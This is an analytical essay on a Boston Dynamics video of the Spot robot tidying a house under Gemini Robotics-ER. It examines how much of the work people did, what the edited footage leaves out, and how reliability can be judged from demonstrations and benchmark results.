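People made nearly everything the model had to work with, though nobody wrote out the order in which Spot should tidy the house. They prepared the system in advance, wrote the list on the whiteboard, and may have stepped in while Spot was moving. Ross and Devraj describe the preparation in some detail and the list briefly, but they report almost nothing about what people did during the run.

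### Preparation

The demonstration began in 2025 at a hackathon, a short event where employees build something outside their normal projects. The engineers, Ross and Devraj, write that it built on earlier work with large language models and with visual foundation models, which are large models trained on images and adaptable to many tasks. They don't name the earlier projects, but two fit the description. One is the 2023 tour guide that ran on ChatGPT. Boston Dynamics' *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models* describes the other, in which a team trained Spot to recognize hazards such as ladders and change its path accordingly. Ross and Devraj don't report how many people took part in the hackathon, how many hours they spent, or how much they added before filming.

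They are more forthcoming about the wording of the prompts. Their first instructions were as short as "take a picture" or "put down an object", and the model didn't behave as they expected. They then added context to one tool after another, including the advice on which camera to use, and found that small changes in wording made a noticeable difference. Presumably somebody ran the robot, saw the model make a poor choice and rewrote a sentence. That is faster than writing a state machine, but it takes much the same knowledge. An engineer had to know that the front cameras can't see the top of a table and notice that the model wasn't taking this into account. The model's good camera choices therefore depend partly on what the engineers knew.

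Ross and Devraj do not mention a map, but if the GoTo tool relied on GraphNav, as seems likely, somebody had already driven Spot through the house. In a 2018 Boston Dynamics film, SpotMini, an earlier version of Spot, walked through an office and a laboratory for six minutes, climbing stairs and avoiding obstacles. According to Engadget's *Boston Dynamics SpotMini robot can find its way around* (2018), people had first driven the robot along a path so that it could build a map. An operator then only had to give it a "go" command.

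Somebody probably had to name the places on the map as well, and names can help a model a good deal. According to Matt Klingensmith, a principal software engineer at Boston Dynamics, when his team asked the tour guide robot who Marc Raibert was (he founded the company), it suggested going to the IT help desk to ask, and went. Nobody had prompted the model to look for help, but it had connected the name of the help desk with asking.

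A place called "shoe rack" would help in the same way, because the name indicates that there is a rack and where to take the shoes. If the map had only "hallway" and "living room", the model would have had to find the rack in a picture. Ross and Devraj don't report which names they used, so it is unclear how much of the plan was already in the names.

The engineers stress that the model had no context for the specific tasks until the robot powered on. If so, nobody had stored a program for shoes or put the day's chores in the prompt. But the engineers could still have spent weeks refining their prompts with the same shoes in the same hallway. They had also chosen the five actions in advance, and none of the indoor chores in the video appears to need a sixth, such as opening a drawer. A list written by a stranger who didn't know what Spot could do would have been a harder test, and the engineers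 do not report one.

### The list

The engineers write that on the day they provided only simple written instructions. Their example instruction about the shoes is 15 words long. In the previous section's reconstruction, moving three shoes took 20 tool calls, and a person with a tablet would have had to make the choices behind each one.

Someone also had to decide to direct the model to the whiteboard. The model had no information about the chores when the robot powered on, so it would not have looked for a list without being directed to it. The engineers may have included a standing instruction to read the board and do what it said, or somebody may have given the model a picture of the board. Either would have taken little work.

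In the video, somebody adds walking the dog to the list after Spot has started. If the model read that line and acted on it, a person gave the robot a new job without any programming. But Ross and Devraj discuss only the shoes and cans, so we can't be certain that the added line started the walk.

### While Spot was working

The engineers compare their part in the run to that of a "team lead" and don't describe it more directly. They write that they provided a high-level list, "trusting Spot and Gemini Robotics do the rest". This suggests that nobody took over the controls during the tidying, but they don't say so explicitly. Between attempts, a person may have put a dropped shoe back by the door or restarted the program. The number of takes is unknown.

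Somebody was almost certainly watching Spot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) requires a trained professional to configure or program any automatic operation, and its definition of an operator includes a person who supervises such an operation. The tablet has a stop button that makes Spot stand still, and pressing it twice quickly cuts power to the motors. Boston Dynamics also tells developers who try its sample grasping program to start a separate software emergency stop and to leave at least 2 meters of space around the object. Supervising takes a person's time, even though the robot is no less autonomous if the supervisor never presses the button.

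A supervisor might have had to do more than watch when Spot handled laundry. Boston Dynamics warns in the manual that soft objects can deform around the gripper's jaws and stay there after it opens. Spot's software may then treat the gripper as empty while a shirt is hanging from it, and the robot may behave unpredictably. An operator can correct the error in a menu on the tablet. None of the model's five actions does this, so a person would have had to make the correction unless a script did. There is no evidence that this happened during filming.

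People had to contribute something else to the game of fetch. Throwing isn't among the model's actions, and an operator could hardly have thrown the ball with the tablet's joysticks, which move the gripper at up to 0.75 meters per second on the fastest setting. A ball released horizontally at that speed from a height of 1 meter would fall for about 0.45 seconds and land 34 centimeters away. The gripper can briefly exceed the limit, but probably not by enough to throw a ball far enough for a dog to chase. The most likely explanation is that somebody programmed a special throwing movement, in which case people did more of the work in this scene than in the tidying.

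### The model in the operator's place

Ross and Devraj compare the model with a person using a tablet. Even in 2021, that person didn't have to steer every joint. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics' Robot Dog Gets an Arm Attachment, Self-Charging Capabilities*, an excerpt from Ars Technica, calls the method "supervised autonomy", in which the user tells the robot what to grab and the robot works out how to use its arm and legs to grab it. To open a door, the user points at the knob and enters which side the hinge is on. The Robot Report describes a "Touch to Grasp" function, with which the user touches an object on the screen.

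The 2025 manual describes a similar function, Pick Up Object, for small, movable objects. The table compares that procedure with what the engineers report about the demonstration.

| Step | A person with the tablet | The demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the object | Drives Spot close to it | The model called GoTo, and Spot walked |
| Choose the object | Touches it in a camera view | The model identified it in an image |
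| Choose the grip | Sets which part of the gripper should make contact, and selects an orientation | Not reported; probably the script or Spot's software |
| Grasp | Waits | Spot's software planned and carried out the movement |
| Check the grasp | Looks at the object and confirms success or failure | The tool reported the result to the model |
| Put the object down | Steers the arm with the controls | The model called PutDown, and a script commanded the arm |

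The model was most like a person operating Spot with a tablet when it chose an object, because its answer replaced the person's tap on the screen. In the engineers' words, the model served as "both the operator and the tablet", since it made the choice and also sent the command.

Putting an object down is a weaker match, because in the manual's procedure a person steers the arm to a nearby position. The engineers' script had to do that steering instead. Spot may have handled more of the placing than this suggests, since Boston Dynamics' *New Self-Charging Enterprise Robot, Remote Operation Software, and Robot Arm* (2021) lists placing among the things the arm can do "manually or semi-autonomously". Either way, whoever wrote the script deserves part of the credit for a shoe landing neatly on the rack.

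An operator also has more options than the model when something goes wrong. If Pick Up Object keeps failing, the manual recommends the Grasp Wizard, which lets a person set the gripper's angle of approach, position and orientation, and then move it gradually toward the object. Ross and Devraj mention the Grasp Wizard when they explain what operators do, but they don't report giving the model any of its finer adjustments. The model could take another picture and choose another point, but a person could also use the joysticks to work the gripper around the shoe.

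The Independent dropped "in many respects" from the engineers' comparison and changed what was being compared. The engineers compared the model's role with an operator's, but the newspaper described the integration of the AI as "identical" to manual control, which could suggest that a person was still at the controls.

### Earlier robots in the house

Boston Dynamics released an earlier housework video in June 2016. Stackpole's *Can Your Dog Do the Dishes?* describes SpotMini loading a dishwasher, throwing out trash and bringing a drink to a man on a couch. The robot then slipped on a banana peel and got up again. To a casual viewer, it may have looked as independent as the robot in the 2026 video.

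According to the company's more careful description, which appears in Robohub's *Boston Dynamics made a new robot* (2016), SpotMini performs some tasks autonomously "but often uses a human for high-level guidance". Hider, in *This robot dog can do chores for you*, accordingly reported that the robot did the chores with human assistance. The Robot Report noted that Boston Dynamics had not specified which tasks were autonomous, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a person had guided the robot to the dishwasher, the trash or both.

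"High-level guidance" is a good description of what Gemini Robotics-ER provided in 2026. For the tidying at least, the model did what the company had often had a person do in 2016. The later robot was not necessarily better at handling objects. The 2016 robot loaded a dishwasher, which may well be harder than dropping cans in a bin, though it had a person to help with the hard parts.

The 2021 film that introduced Spot's arm is harder to judge. Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics’ Spot robot shows off its grabbing skills in new video* quotes the company's statement that Spot "finds and picks up objects (trash)". The full description, reproduced by the blog Why Evolution Is True, also mentions a tablet "that lets users do remote operations", alongside the API that the company used to program the behavior. The filmmakers may have used the tablet, or it may only have been another product that worked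 with the arm. The blogger took the word "programmed" to mean that Spot did not find the trash by itself, but was not sure.

Whether programmers wrote the 2021 routines in advance or operators used the tablet as they went along, people decided what Spot should look for and what it should do next. In 2026, the model made those decisions based on a written goal.

Boston Dynamics had already let a language model choose what Spot did next in its 2023 tour guide project, which also came out of an internal hackathon. ChatGPT could send the robot to a nearby location, have it speak, or have it ask the visitors a question, and the developers prompted it to choose exactly one action at a time. People supplied the map, the description of the commands, and a personality, such as "snarky". They also scripted Spot to turn its arm toward the nearest person and move its gripper like a puppet's mouth while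 it talked.

A separate model, BLIP-2, turned camera images into short captions about once a second, and ChatGPT received the captions instead of the images. A caption such as "a yellow robot is working on a car in a factory" can prompt a story, but it doesn't give a robot enough information to pick up an object. Gemini Robotics-ER received the images directly and could identify the particular shoe Spot should grasp.

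The tour also had a low bar for success, as Klingensmith admits, since the robot only had to walk around and talk about what it saw. It kept telling visitors that Stretch, the company's logistics robot, was for yoga, which did no harm because the tour was meant to entertain. In the 2026 tidying demonstration, a mistake about an object could send the gripper to the wrong place, and anyone could check afterwards whether the shoes were on the rack. Klingensmith had hoped in 2023 that people would one day assign a robot a task just by talking to it, and a handwritten list comes close.

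### Is "with little human input" a fair description?

That description is fair for giving the finished system another familiar kind of chore, where a person writes a sentence and the model works out the steps. It is misleading for the project as a whole, because preparing the demonstration almost certainly took people longer than it would have taken them to put away the shoes and cans themselves.

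Whether that preparation was worthwhile depends on how often people can reuse it. The tools and their descriptions should work in another house with few changes. A map and its place names work in only one house, and may need updating when the furniture moves. A chore that needs a new kind of movement, such as wiping a table, would require another tool and probably more trial and error with the wording. Spread over a year of daily tidying, the preparation might come to a few minutes per chore or much less, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many hours the engineers spent.

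It is plausible but unconfirmed that people gave little or no input during the run itself. Ross and Devraj's account supports a narrower claim, that the model, not a person, chose the objects and the order of the steps when Spot tidied up the shoes and cans. The Independent makes a stronger claim by using the word "independently", and only a record of every command sent from a tablet during filming would show whether it is true.

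Outsiders can more easily examine the preparation for the later popcorn demonstration, because Hansen and Xu announced that its code was available on GitHub, a software-sharing site. Ross and Devraj's post contains one prompt and no code.

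## What does the video leave unshown?

Boston Dynamics has not published how many times Spot attempted the chores before the company had the two minutes of footage it released. Viewers would need that number and several others to judge whether Spot could put the shoes on the rack again, and hardly any of them are public.

| What a viewer would need | What is public |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Nothing |
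| Failures | None from the run itself; Ross and Devraj mention only early prompts that did not produce the expected behavior |
| Editing | Nothing about cuts, or about whether Spot did the chores in one run |
| Playback speed | Nothing |
| Total time | Only the length of the film, about two minutes according to QOSHE |
| Waiting time for the model | Nothing; the engineers describe the calls and replies but not their pace |
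| Preparation of the house | Work on the prompts and tools, but not who arranged the rooms or how |
| Changes of objects or rooms | Shoes and soda cans in one home; no second home and no swapped objects |
| Staff standing by | Nothing |

The film fits four indoor chores, a dog walk and a game of fetch into about two minutes, or roughly 20 seconds each. In the reconstruction of the shoe chore, moving three shoes and checking for more took 20 tool calls. If each call took ten seconds, including the walking, that chore alone would last 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Ten seconds is a guess, and there may have been fewer shoes, but Boston Dynamics very probably cut the footage, sped it up or both. Spot could also have spent considerable time waiting. If the model took five seconds to choose each call, Spot would stand still for two minutes in total while tidying four shoes.

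Cutting is normal and often sensible. The journalist Evan Ackerman, who has watched tens of thousands of robot videos, recommends keeping them to one to three minutes and showing the most interesting parts. But in *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, Ackerman also wants any help the robot is getting to be stated in the video itself, not just in the description, because viewers often can't tell what the robot is doing on its own. Ackerman likes to see about 15 seconds of things going wrong at the end, so that nobody thinks everything worked the first time. In press descriptions of Spot's video, the closest thing to an outtake is the dog refusing to play fetch, which isn't a failure by the robot.

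Playback speed can badly mislead people. In *Being Honest Robot Videos Motion Capture Speedup Rates and Teleoperation* (Hizook, 2012), the roboticist Travis Deyle asked researchers to put labels such as "Under Teleoperation" or "50 x Realtime" in a corner of the picture. One of his examples was a Berkeley robot that took 20 to 25 minutes to fold each towel. The video ran at 50 times normal speed but gave that figure only in its title. CNET reported that the robot could fold up to 25 towels per minute, at least 500 times its actual rate. Neither The Asia Business Daily nor QOSHE mentions a speed label on Spot's video.

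Boston Dynamics has disclosed more about other videos. In 2019, its caption for a video of the humanoid robot Atlas doing gymnastics gave a success rate of about 80%, according to CTV News' *Rise of the robots* (2019). In 2021, Boston Dynamics' *Leaps Bounds and Backflips* described how the company filmed Atlas on an obstacle course. The robot got one vault right about half the time, and otherwise cleared the beam but fell backward. The crew kept filming until they had a take everybody was happy with. Atlas was working at the limit of its abilities, so these rates don't indicate how often Spot can pick up shoes. But they show that a polished video can include a behavior that fails about half the time, and that the company sometimes publishes success rates. It would still be unfair to treat the absence of a rate here as a sign that Spot did badly.

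The arrangement of the house may matter as much as the number of takes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) tested two trained control programs on folding T-shirts with two robot arms, from five starting arrangements. The programs succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A film crew that used only one of the three easy arrangements would have recorded no failures. After somebody reorganized the lab, one program went from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8, with the shirt laid out as before.

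Spot may well cope better with a change of scene than the shirt-folding programs, which learned from human demonstrations of that one task. Gemini Robotics-ER is a much more general model, and Spot's grasping software was not written for one hallway. Ross and Devraj say that the model can adapt to different situations, but they report no test in a second house or with different shoes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that someone who did not train the robot evaluate it, because the people who trained it know how to set up a scene for success.

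On possible staff involvement, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica for its June 2026 article *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that viewers should take a demonstration "with a very big pinch of salt" unless the company explicitly calls it completely autonomous. Ross and Devraj don't call the tidying completely autonomous, and the company used the phrase "completely autonomously" about industrial sites.

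### The dog walk

The largest gap in the account is the outdoor walk. Ross and Devraj's post covers the tidying but not the leash or the dog, so readers have to infer from the five actions the model had indoors what it could have done on the walk.

Spot is probably physically able to hold a leash while walking, and the five actions could cover a simple version of the chore. The model could send Spot to the leash, choose a point on it in a picture, call PickUp, and then call GoTo with an outdoor destination, if someone had extended the map that far. Spot would walk there and the dog would come along, but none of these steps requires the model to have any information about the dog.

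Walking a dog also requires someone to fasten the leash to its collar. A person probably did this, because a two-jawed gripper is poorly suited to working a small metal clip. If the house door was closed, someone also had to open it, since the model had no tool for doors. Whoever holds the leash normally waits when the dog stops to sniff and gives way a little when it pulls. None of the described tools does this, and no source reports whether Spot did.

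An operator may instead have driven Spot through the whole scene with a tablet. Steering it along a path this way is routine, but that isn't evidence that anyone did so here. The engineers' account of the day doesn't resolve the question either, because the company may have filmed the outdoor scenes on another day.

So a viewer can't conclude from the walk that the model recognized the dog, chose the route, reacted to a tug on the leash or decided when to go home. The game of fetch is even weaker evidence of what the model did, because none of the tools described throws anything. Deyle was willing to exempt performances and entertainment from labeling, and the scene in the snow is plainly a joke, but it appears in the same two minutes as chores that many people took as evidence of what Spot can do.

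### What does one success prove?

Suppose nothing was hidden and Spot put away the shoes on its first and only try. A common way to express what this proves is a 95% lower confidence bound, the success rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. The observer rules out lower rates because they would make the result even rarer.

If the true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the bound:

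p = 0.05^(1/n)

For one success the bound is 5%, so a robot that failed at 19 out of 20 attempts could still have produced the film, with some luck. Spot may be more reliable than that, but one success isn't enough to show it. Five successes out of five raise the bound to about 55%, and it takes 14 in a row to pass 80%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, gives the same formula in terms of failures. After 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8%.

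Demonstrating very high reliability takes far more evidence. Rodney Brooks argues in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. By the formula, demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take almost 3,000 successes in a row, or about 500 hours of tidying at ten minutes each.

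Missing outtakes matter because a single failure raises the number of tries needed to put the bound above 80% from 14 to 22.

The formula also assumes that the number of tries doesn't depend on how they turn out. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) warn against running a robot until enough good results appear, and recommend fixing the number of runs in advance. But film crews usually stop when they have a good take. If a robot succeeds one time in five and the crew is prepared to film it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A published success may therefore be weaker evidence than a single try reported whatever its result, and how much weaker depends on the number of takes.

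Counting every shoe or every chore in the film as a separate trial would not give a valid larger n. The chores are different tasks, and success with a can is little evidence of success with shirts. Shoes in the same hallway share the same light, map and floor. *Physical AI* counts even an episode of 1,000 steps as one trial, so an unbroken run that puts away four shoes is one success at tidying shoes. Vincent and colleagues also require conditions to stay the same between tries, and give changing light at sunset as an example of a violation.

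People have to agree on what a success is before they can count successes. Three of the researchers working with Kress-Gazit once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. A shoe that ends up upside down on the rack, or half off the edge, would cause the same disagreement, because the only requirement in the example instruction is that the shoes be on the rack.

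Published robotics research often falls short of these standards too. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robots handling objects often use only 10 to 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real-world runs for each reported success rate, which keeps the margin of error to ten percentage points at most. If Boston Dynamics had tallied 20 runs for its blog, its sample size would have been within the normal range for a research paper.

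### How small errors add up

A chore is a series of actions, and one failed action can spoil it. In 2021, Ben Stephens, who led the work on Atlas's controls, told Boston Dynamics that every movement on the obstacle course had a small chance of failure, and that over almost 90 seconds "those probabilities add up".

For Spot, four shoes at six calls each make 24 calls. If the calls are independent, all have the same chance of success, and nothing corrects a mistake, then the chance that all 24 succeed is 0.99²⁴, or 79%, when each call succeeds 99% of the time, and 0.95²⁴, or 29%, when each succeeds 95% of the time. To finish 95% of its runs without an error, Spot would need to get about 99.8% of its calls right.

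If Spot notices every failure and tries again once, the chance of completing the whole chore rises from 29% to about 94%. A call that succeeds 95% of the time then fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the chance that all 24 calls succeed is 0.9975²⁴. This improvement is the best argument for the engineers' design, in which each tool reports back and the model can change its plan. A reliable system may still look clumsy. At 95% per call, Spot would make about one mistake per run on average, so an unedited film would often show it missing a shoe and reaching again.

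However, Spot can retry only if it detects that it has failed. If it detects only half of its failures, the chance of finishing falls from 94% to about 53%. A tool can easily report an empty gripper, but detecting that Spot has picked up the wrong shoe or that a sneaker has slid off the back of the rack is much harder. The final picture of the floor might show a shoe that is still by the door, but not one that has fallen behind the furniture.

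Some calls are also more likely to fail than others. Spot probably almost always succeeds at walking a short distance or taking a photograph, so most failures would come from grasping and placing. Four shoes require eight of those calls, out of 24 in total. If each of the eight succeeds 95% of the time and the other calls always work, the chance of a run without errors is 66%, even with no retries.

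The weakest assumption in all of these figures is that failures are independent. Suppose that Spot gets 99% of its calls right in a bright hallway and 91% in a dark one, and spends half its time in each. Its average is 95%, but it would complete 79% of its runs in the bright hallway and 10% in the dark one, or 44% overall instead of 29%. Failures that share a cause tend to occur in the same runs, so more of the other runs have none. Shared causes also make retries less useful. If Spot can't grip a certain slipper from above, a second attempt from above will fail too, and the 94% is too optimistic.

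Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), points to calibration errors and wear as causes that many trials share. In its example, a robot that handles vials completes a demonstration but doesn't deliver usable samples when it works all day.

The model's earlier mistakes may also make later calls more likely to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines this effect in language models and calls it self-conditioning. The researchers reviewed failures on several sets of tasks, looking for cases in which the model kept repeating a mistake until the attempt failed. About 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, resembled this pattern. They caution that deciding which steps count as correct is partly a matter of judgment. Nobody has published a similar analysis of Gemini Robotics-ER on Spot, but it too works from a conversation that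 contains its earlier calls, so an early misunderstanding about which shoes belong on the rack could affect every shoe after it.

### Possible is not the same as reliable

Ross and Devraj could fairly reply that they never claimed a success rate. They call the project an experimental step, and a demonstration can prove that something is possible without measuring how often it happens. One genuine success, whether on the first take or the twentieth, is enough to refute anybody who thought a vision-language model could not direct a four-legged robot through a household chore.

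If a hidden operator steered the arm at a difficult moment, the video proves only that Spot can do the chore with human help, which operators with tablets had already shown. Even the modest claim depends on who controlled the robot, and the engineers' description of the model's role is good but incomplete evidence of that.

A single video can't establish how reliable a robot is. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that there is always a gap between a demonstration and a robot's real capability. A robot that can pour a glass of wine may not be able to pour from any bottle into any glass in any room. Levine wants large evaluations in real environments, with numerical results.

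A useful record of such an evaluation would be fairly short. *Physical AI*, the survey with the formula for failures, asks researchers to record every failed attempt and to separate runs that succeeded unaided from those that needed a retry or human help. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) also asks for logs of human interventions, videos of representative failures and a note of which trials came from the same session, because these may not be independent. For the shoes, the record would list runs in several hallways, with the time each one took, the number of shoes on the rack at the end and each time somebody stepped in.

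## How often do systems like this succeed when they are tested?

Neither Boston Dynamics nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a success rate for the chore system in the video, and Hansen and Xu give none for the later popcorn demonstration. Any estimate has to rest on related systems, all of which differ importantly from Spot. Some used the same planner on another robot, and others attempted much harder chores than putting shoes on a rack, mostly in simulation.

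### The same planner on other robots

The closest match is a set of experiments in DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. ER 1.5 was the orchestrator, choosing each step while a VLA controlled the movements. The eight chores were split evenly between ALOHA, a two-armed robot, and a pair of Franka arms. One chore was to pack all the ingredients for a mushroom risotto into a basket. Another, putting blocks in a drawer, took nine steps. Some chores also required a web search, for instance to find out how to sort trash.

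The main score was progress, which gives credit for a partly finished chore. In the risotto task, the mushrooms, the rice and the stock cubes were each worth a quarter of the points, and doing nothing unrelated was worth the last quarter. A robot that forgot only the stock cubes would score 75% without finishing the chore.

ER 1.5 and the VLA together often scored close to 80%, while the VLA alone reached 44% at best. The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator with the same VLA. ER 1.5 made nearly twice as much progress as Flash on the more complex chores.

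| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement by the VLA | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the difference. Movement failures fell too, although the VLA was the same, perhaps because ER 1.5 gave it instructions that were easier to carry out.

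The first two causes matter most for Spot because they came from ER 1.5, which did much the same job in both systems. ER 1.5's mistakes caused 13% of subtasks to fail in DeepMind's tests. The other 9% failed because of the VLA, which Spot did not use. Spot's tidying was probably easier to plan, since it needed no web search and repeated a few actions. Even so, 13% would be a high failure rate for a chore with many steps, unless the robot detected and corrected its mistakes.

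### A planner without an arm

ER 1.5 did much worse in an independent test. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arm. The researchers, at the company Andon Labs, chose a simple robot so they could test the planner without a VLA. The model called tools, much as it did on Spot, to take a photo, drive a certain distance, turn, go to coordinates on a map, or send somebody a message.

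The six tasks were all parts of one errand, delivering butter to a person. Each model tried each task five times, and a run counted as a success only if it met every criterion within the time limit. ER 1.5 succeeded in 8 of its 30 runs (27%), and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 (40%). Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95%, though nobody had told them the tasks or the layout of the building in advance.

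ER 1.5 found the packages near the exit in all five runs and identified the bag that probably held the butter in two. It succeeded once at covering a long route in stages of at most 4 meters. It never succeeded at the other three tasks, which were noticing that the recipient had moved, waiting until the recipient confirmed taking the butter, and completing the errand from start to finish.

The 27% probably understates how well ER 1.5 could direct Spot. ER 1.5 always succeeded at the task most like Spot's, going to a place and finding objects there. Recognizing a shoe is also easier than picking out a grocery bag by a snowflake and the words "keep refrigerated". Two of the three tasks it always failed depended on what a person was doing, which hardly matters when picking up shoes and cans. Sharrock and colleagues say ER 1.5's main weakness is spatial reasoning, such as reading maps and working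 out coordinates. If Spot's GoTo tool accepted place names, as seems likely, the model didn't need this skill. But the tested robot had no arm, so the test leaves out handling objects, the part of tidying that is most likely to fail.

Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning did not improve the score, whereas DeepMind found that ER 1.5 was a much better orchestrator than a general-purpose model. These findings are compatible because DeepMind compared ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than Pro, and used chores that involved choosing and handling objects, which should favor ER 1.5. The gap of 4 runs in 30 in the Andon Labs test could also easily be chance. Both tests date from autumn 2025, and Andon Labs does not appear to have repeated its test with ER 1.6 or ER 2.

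### Knowing when a chore is done

DeepMind's newest planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directed robots better than version 1.6 in all three setups that Hansen and Xu describe: a VLA moving a real robot, a VLA moving a simulated one, and a person remotely controlling the robot while the model chose the steps. The third is the most informative about planning, because a person rarely fumbles a grasp, so most of the remaining failures should come from the model. Hansen and Xu chart the results but don't give the scores in their text, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) adds that robots can now "more reliably" carry out sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, but doesn't give a success rate.

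Hansen and Xu do give figures for two narrower skills. The first is judging how much of a task is complete. The model watches a video of the task and assigns each frame to one of five levels, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right level 57.4% of the time. If all five levels were equally common, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Suppose Spot has four shoes to put away. With three on the rack, the chore is 75% complete, which is the fourth level of progress, and with all four it reaches the fifth. A robot that confused those two levels would either stop with a shoe still by the door or keep looking for a fifth shoe. The 57.4% score can't be used to tell how often that happens, because it counts near misses and large errors the same way. It does suggest that a robot should not stop working based on a single progress estimate. For shoes, checking a final photograph of the floor is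 simpler.

The second skill is finding the moment in a video when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 scored 91.3% for accuracy, and the frame it chose was on average 0.96 seconds from the correct one. An error of that size is harmless when a robot is putting a shoe on a rack, but if it is filling a 250-milliliter cup in five seconds, 0.96 seconds amounts to 48 milliliters, enough to make a nearly full cup overflow.

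Spot's model didn't have to work out when each grasp had ended either, because a tool reported it. The model only had to judge whether the whole chore was finished, and it could do that from a photograph while nothing was moving.

### Complete household tasks in simulation

The largest body of results for whole chores comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base works in simulated houses. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 100 tasks in seven houses and gave teams 200 human demonstrations of each task to learn from. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People controlling the simulated robot took almost six minutes per task on average, and the robot's time limit was one and a half times as long.

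Each task has a list of conditions that must hold at the end, and a run counts as a full success only if all of them do. A partial-credit score, Q, is the fraction of conditions the robot met. If the task is to put away four shoes, a robot that puts away three might get a Q of 0.75, but the run would not count as a full success.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rule clarifications require a team to submit one attempt at each version of a task, all from a single evaluation of its final system. Unlike a filmmaker, a team may not repeat a task and keep the best result. The organizers also ran the top entries on hidden versions, which the teams could not use for tuning.

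| System | Tests | Full success | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2025 | 50 tasks, 10 hidden versions each | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| Second place in 2026 | 100 tasks, 20 hidden versions each | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| Ninth place in 2026 | 100 tasks, 10 public versions each | 27.3% | 0.446 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026 | 100 tasks, 10 public versions each | 45.4% | 0.641 |

The first row comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the second from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). The last comes from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) and is based on the researchers' own tests.

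Results on public versions of a test can slightly overstate how well a system performs. In 2025, the fourth-placed team completed 12.8% of the public runs but only 7.6% of the hidden ones. There was no such drop for He and colleagues, whose own tests had given 40.9%.

The share of completed chores more than tripled in a year, although the 2026 robots had less time and a different set of tasks. Even the second-best team succeeded in only 41.2% of its runs. Together with its average Q of 0.615, that rate implies that its failed runs met, on average, only about a third of their conditions.

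Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The 2025 winner, the Robot Learning Collective, reported that its robot had almost solved some tasks and failed others in all ten trials. In 2026, the Shanghai system completed 45.4% of its runs but succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. A film crew recording all ten tries at each task could therefore have shown the robot succeeding at 88 of them, even though it failed more than half the time.

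Small changes in a room can have large effects. The learned control program of Larchenko and colleagues, who also won in 2025, scored 0.757 on cooking bacon that year and zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new versions of the task, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimeters below its position in the demonstrations. That probably explains part of the drop, but the program also scored zero in the other three.

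These rates don't transfer directly to Spot. Most BEHAVIOR tasks are harder than putting away shoes, since many require two hands, several rooms or appliances. Spot's grasping software was also a finished product, while poor dexterity was the most common cause of failure for Larchenko and colleagues' learned program. But the simulated robots had 200 demonstrations of each task, while Spot's model had none. A reasonable guess is that Spot did better than 41% at shoes in the hallway where its engineers had prepared it, and would do considerably worse at a random selection of chores.

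### General models with tools

Larchenko and colleagues also tried a design much closer to Spot's. For 14 of the 100 tasks, they replaced their learned program with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and gave it three tools. One returned camera images, one gave each pixel's position in the room, and one moved the robot to a goal, such as a new position for the gripper. Astra averaged a Q of 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the learned program.

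The comparison somewhat favors Astra. The team practiced 27 tasks with it and chose 14 on which the learned program was weak, and on which Astra had done better or there was little to lose. Before the evaluation, Astra practiced each task in the simulator, where it could save the scene, try a difficult step and start again, and it kept its notes from those sessions. Spot's engineers describe nothing comparable, although their trial and error with the prompts had a similar purpose.

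Astra was also slow. A typical run took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused whenever the model was computing.

At first, the team's system estimated positions from image pixels, and the gripper missed objects by centimeters. Measuring the positions with a depth camera solved that. The team thought such changes to the tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts. Ross and Devraj put more emphasis on wording, possibly because Spot's grasping command already turns a pixel into a position, so they never had to solve that problem.

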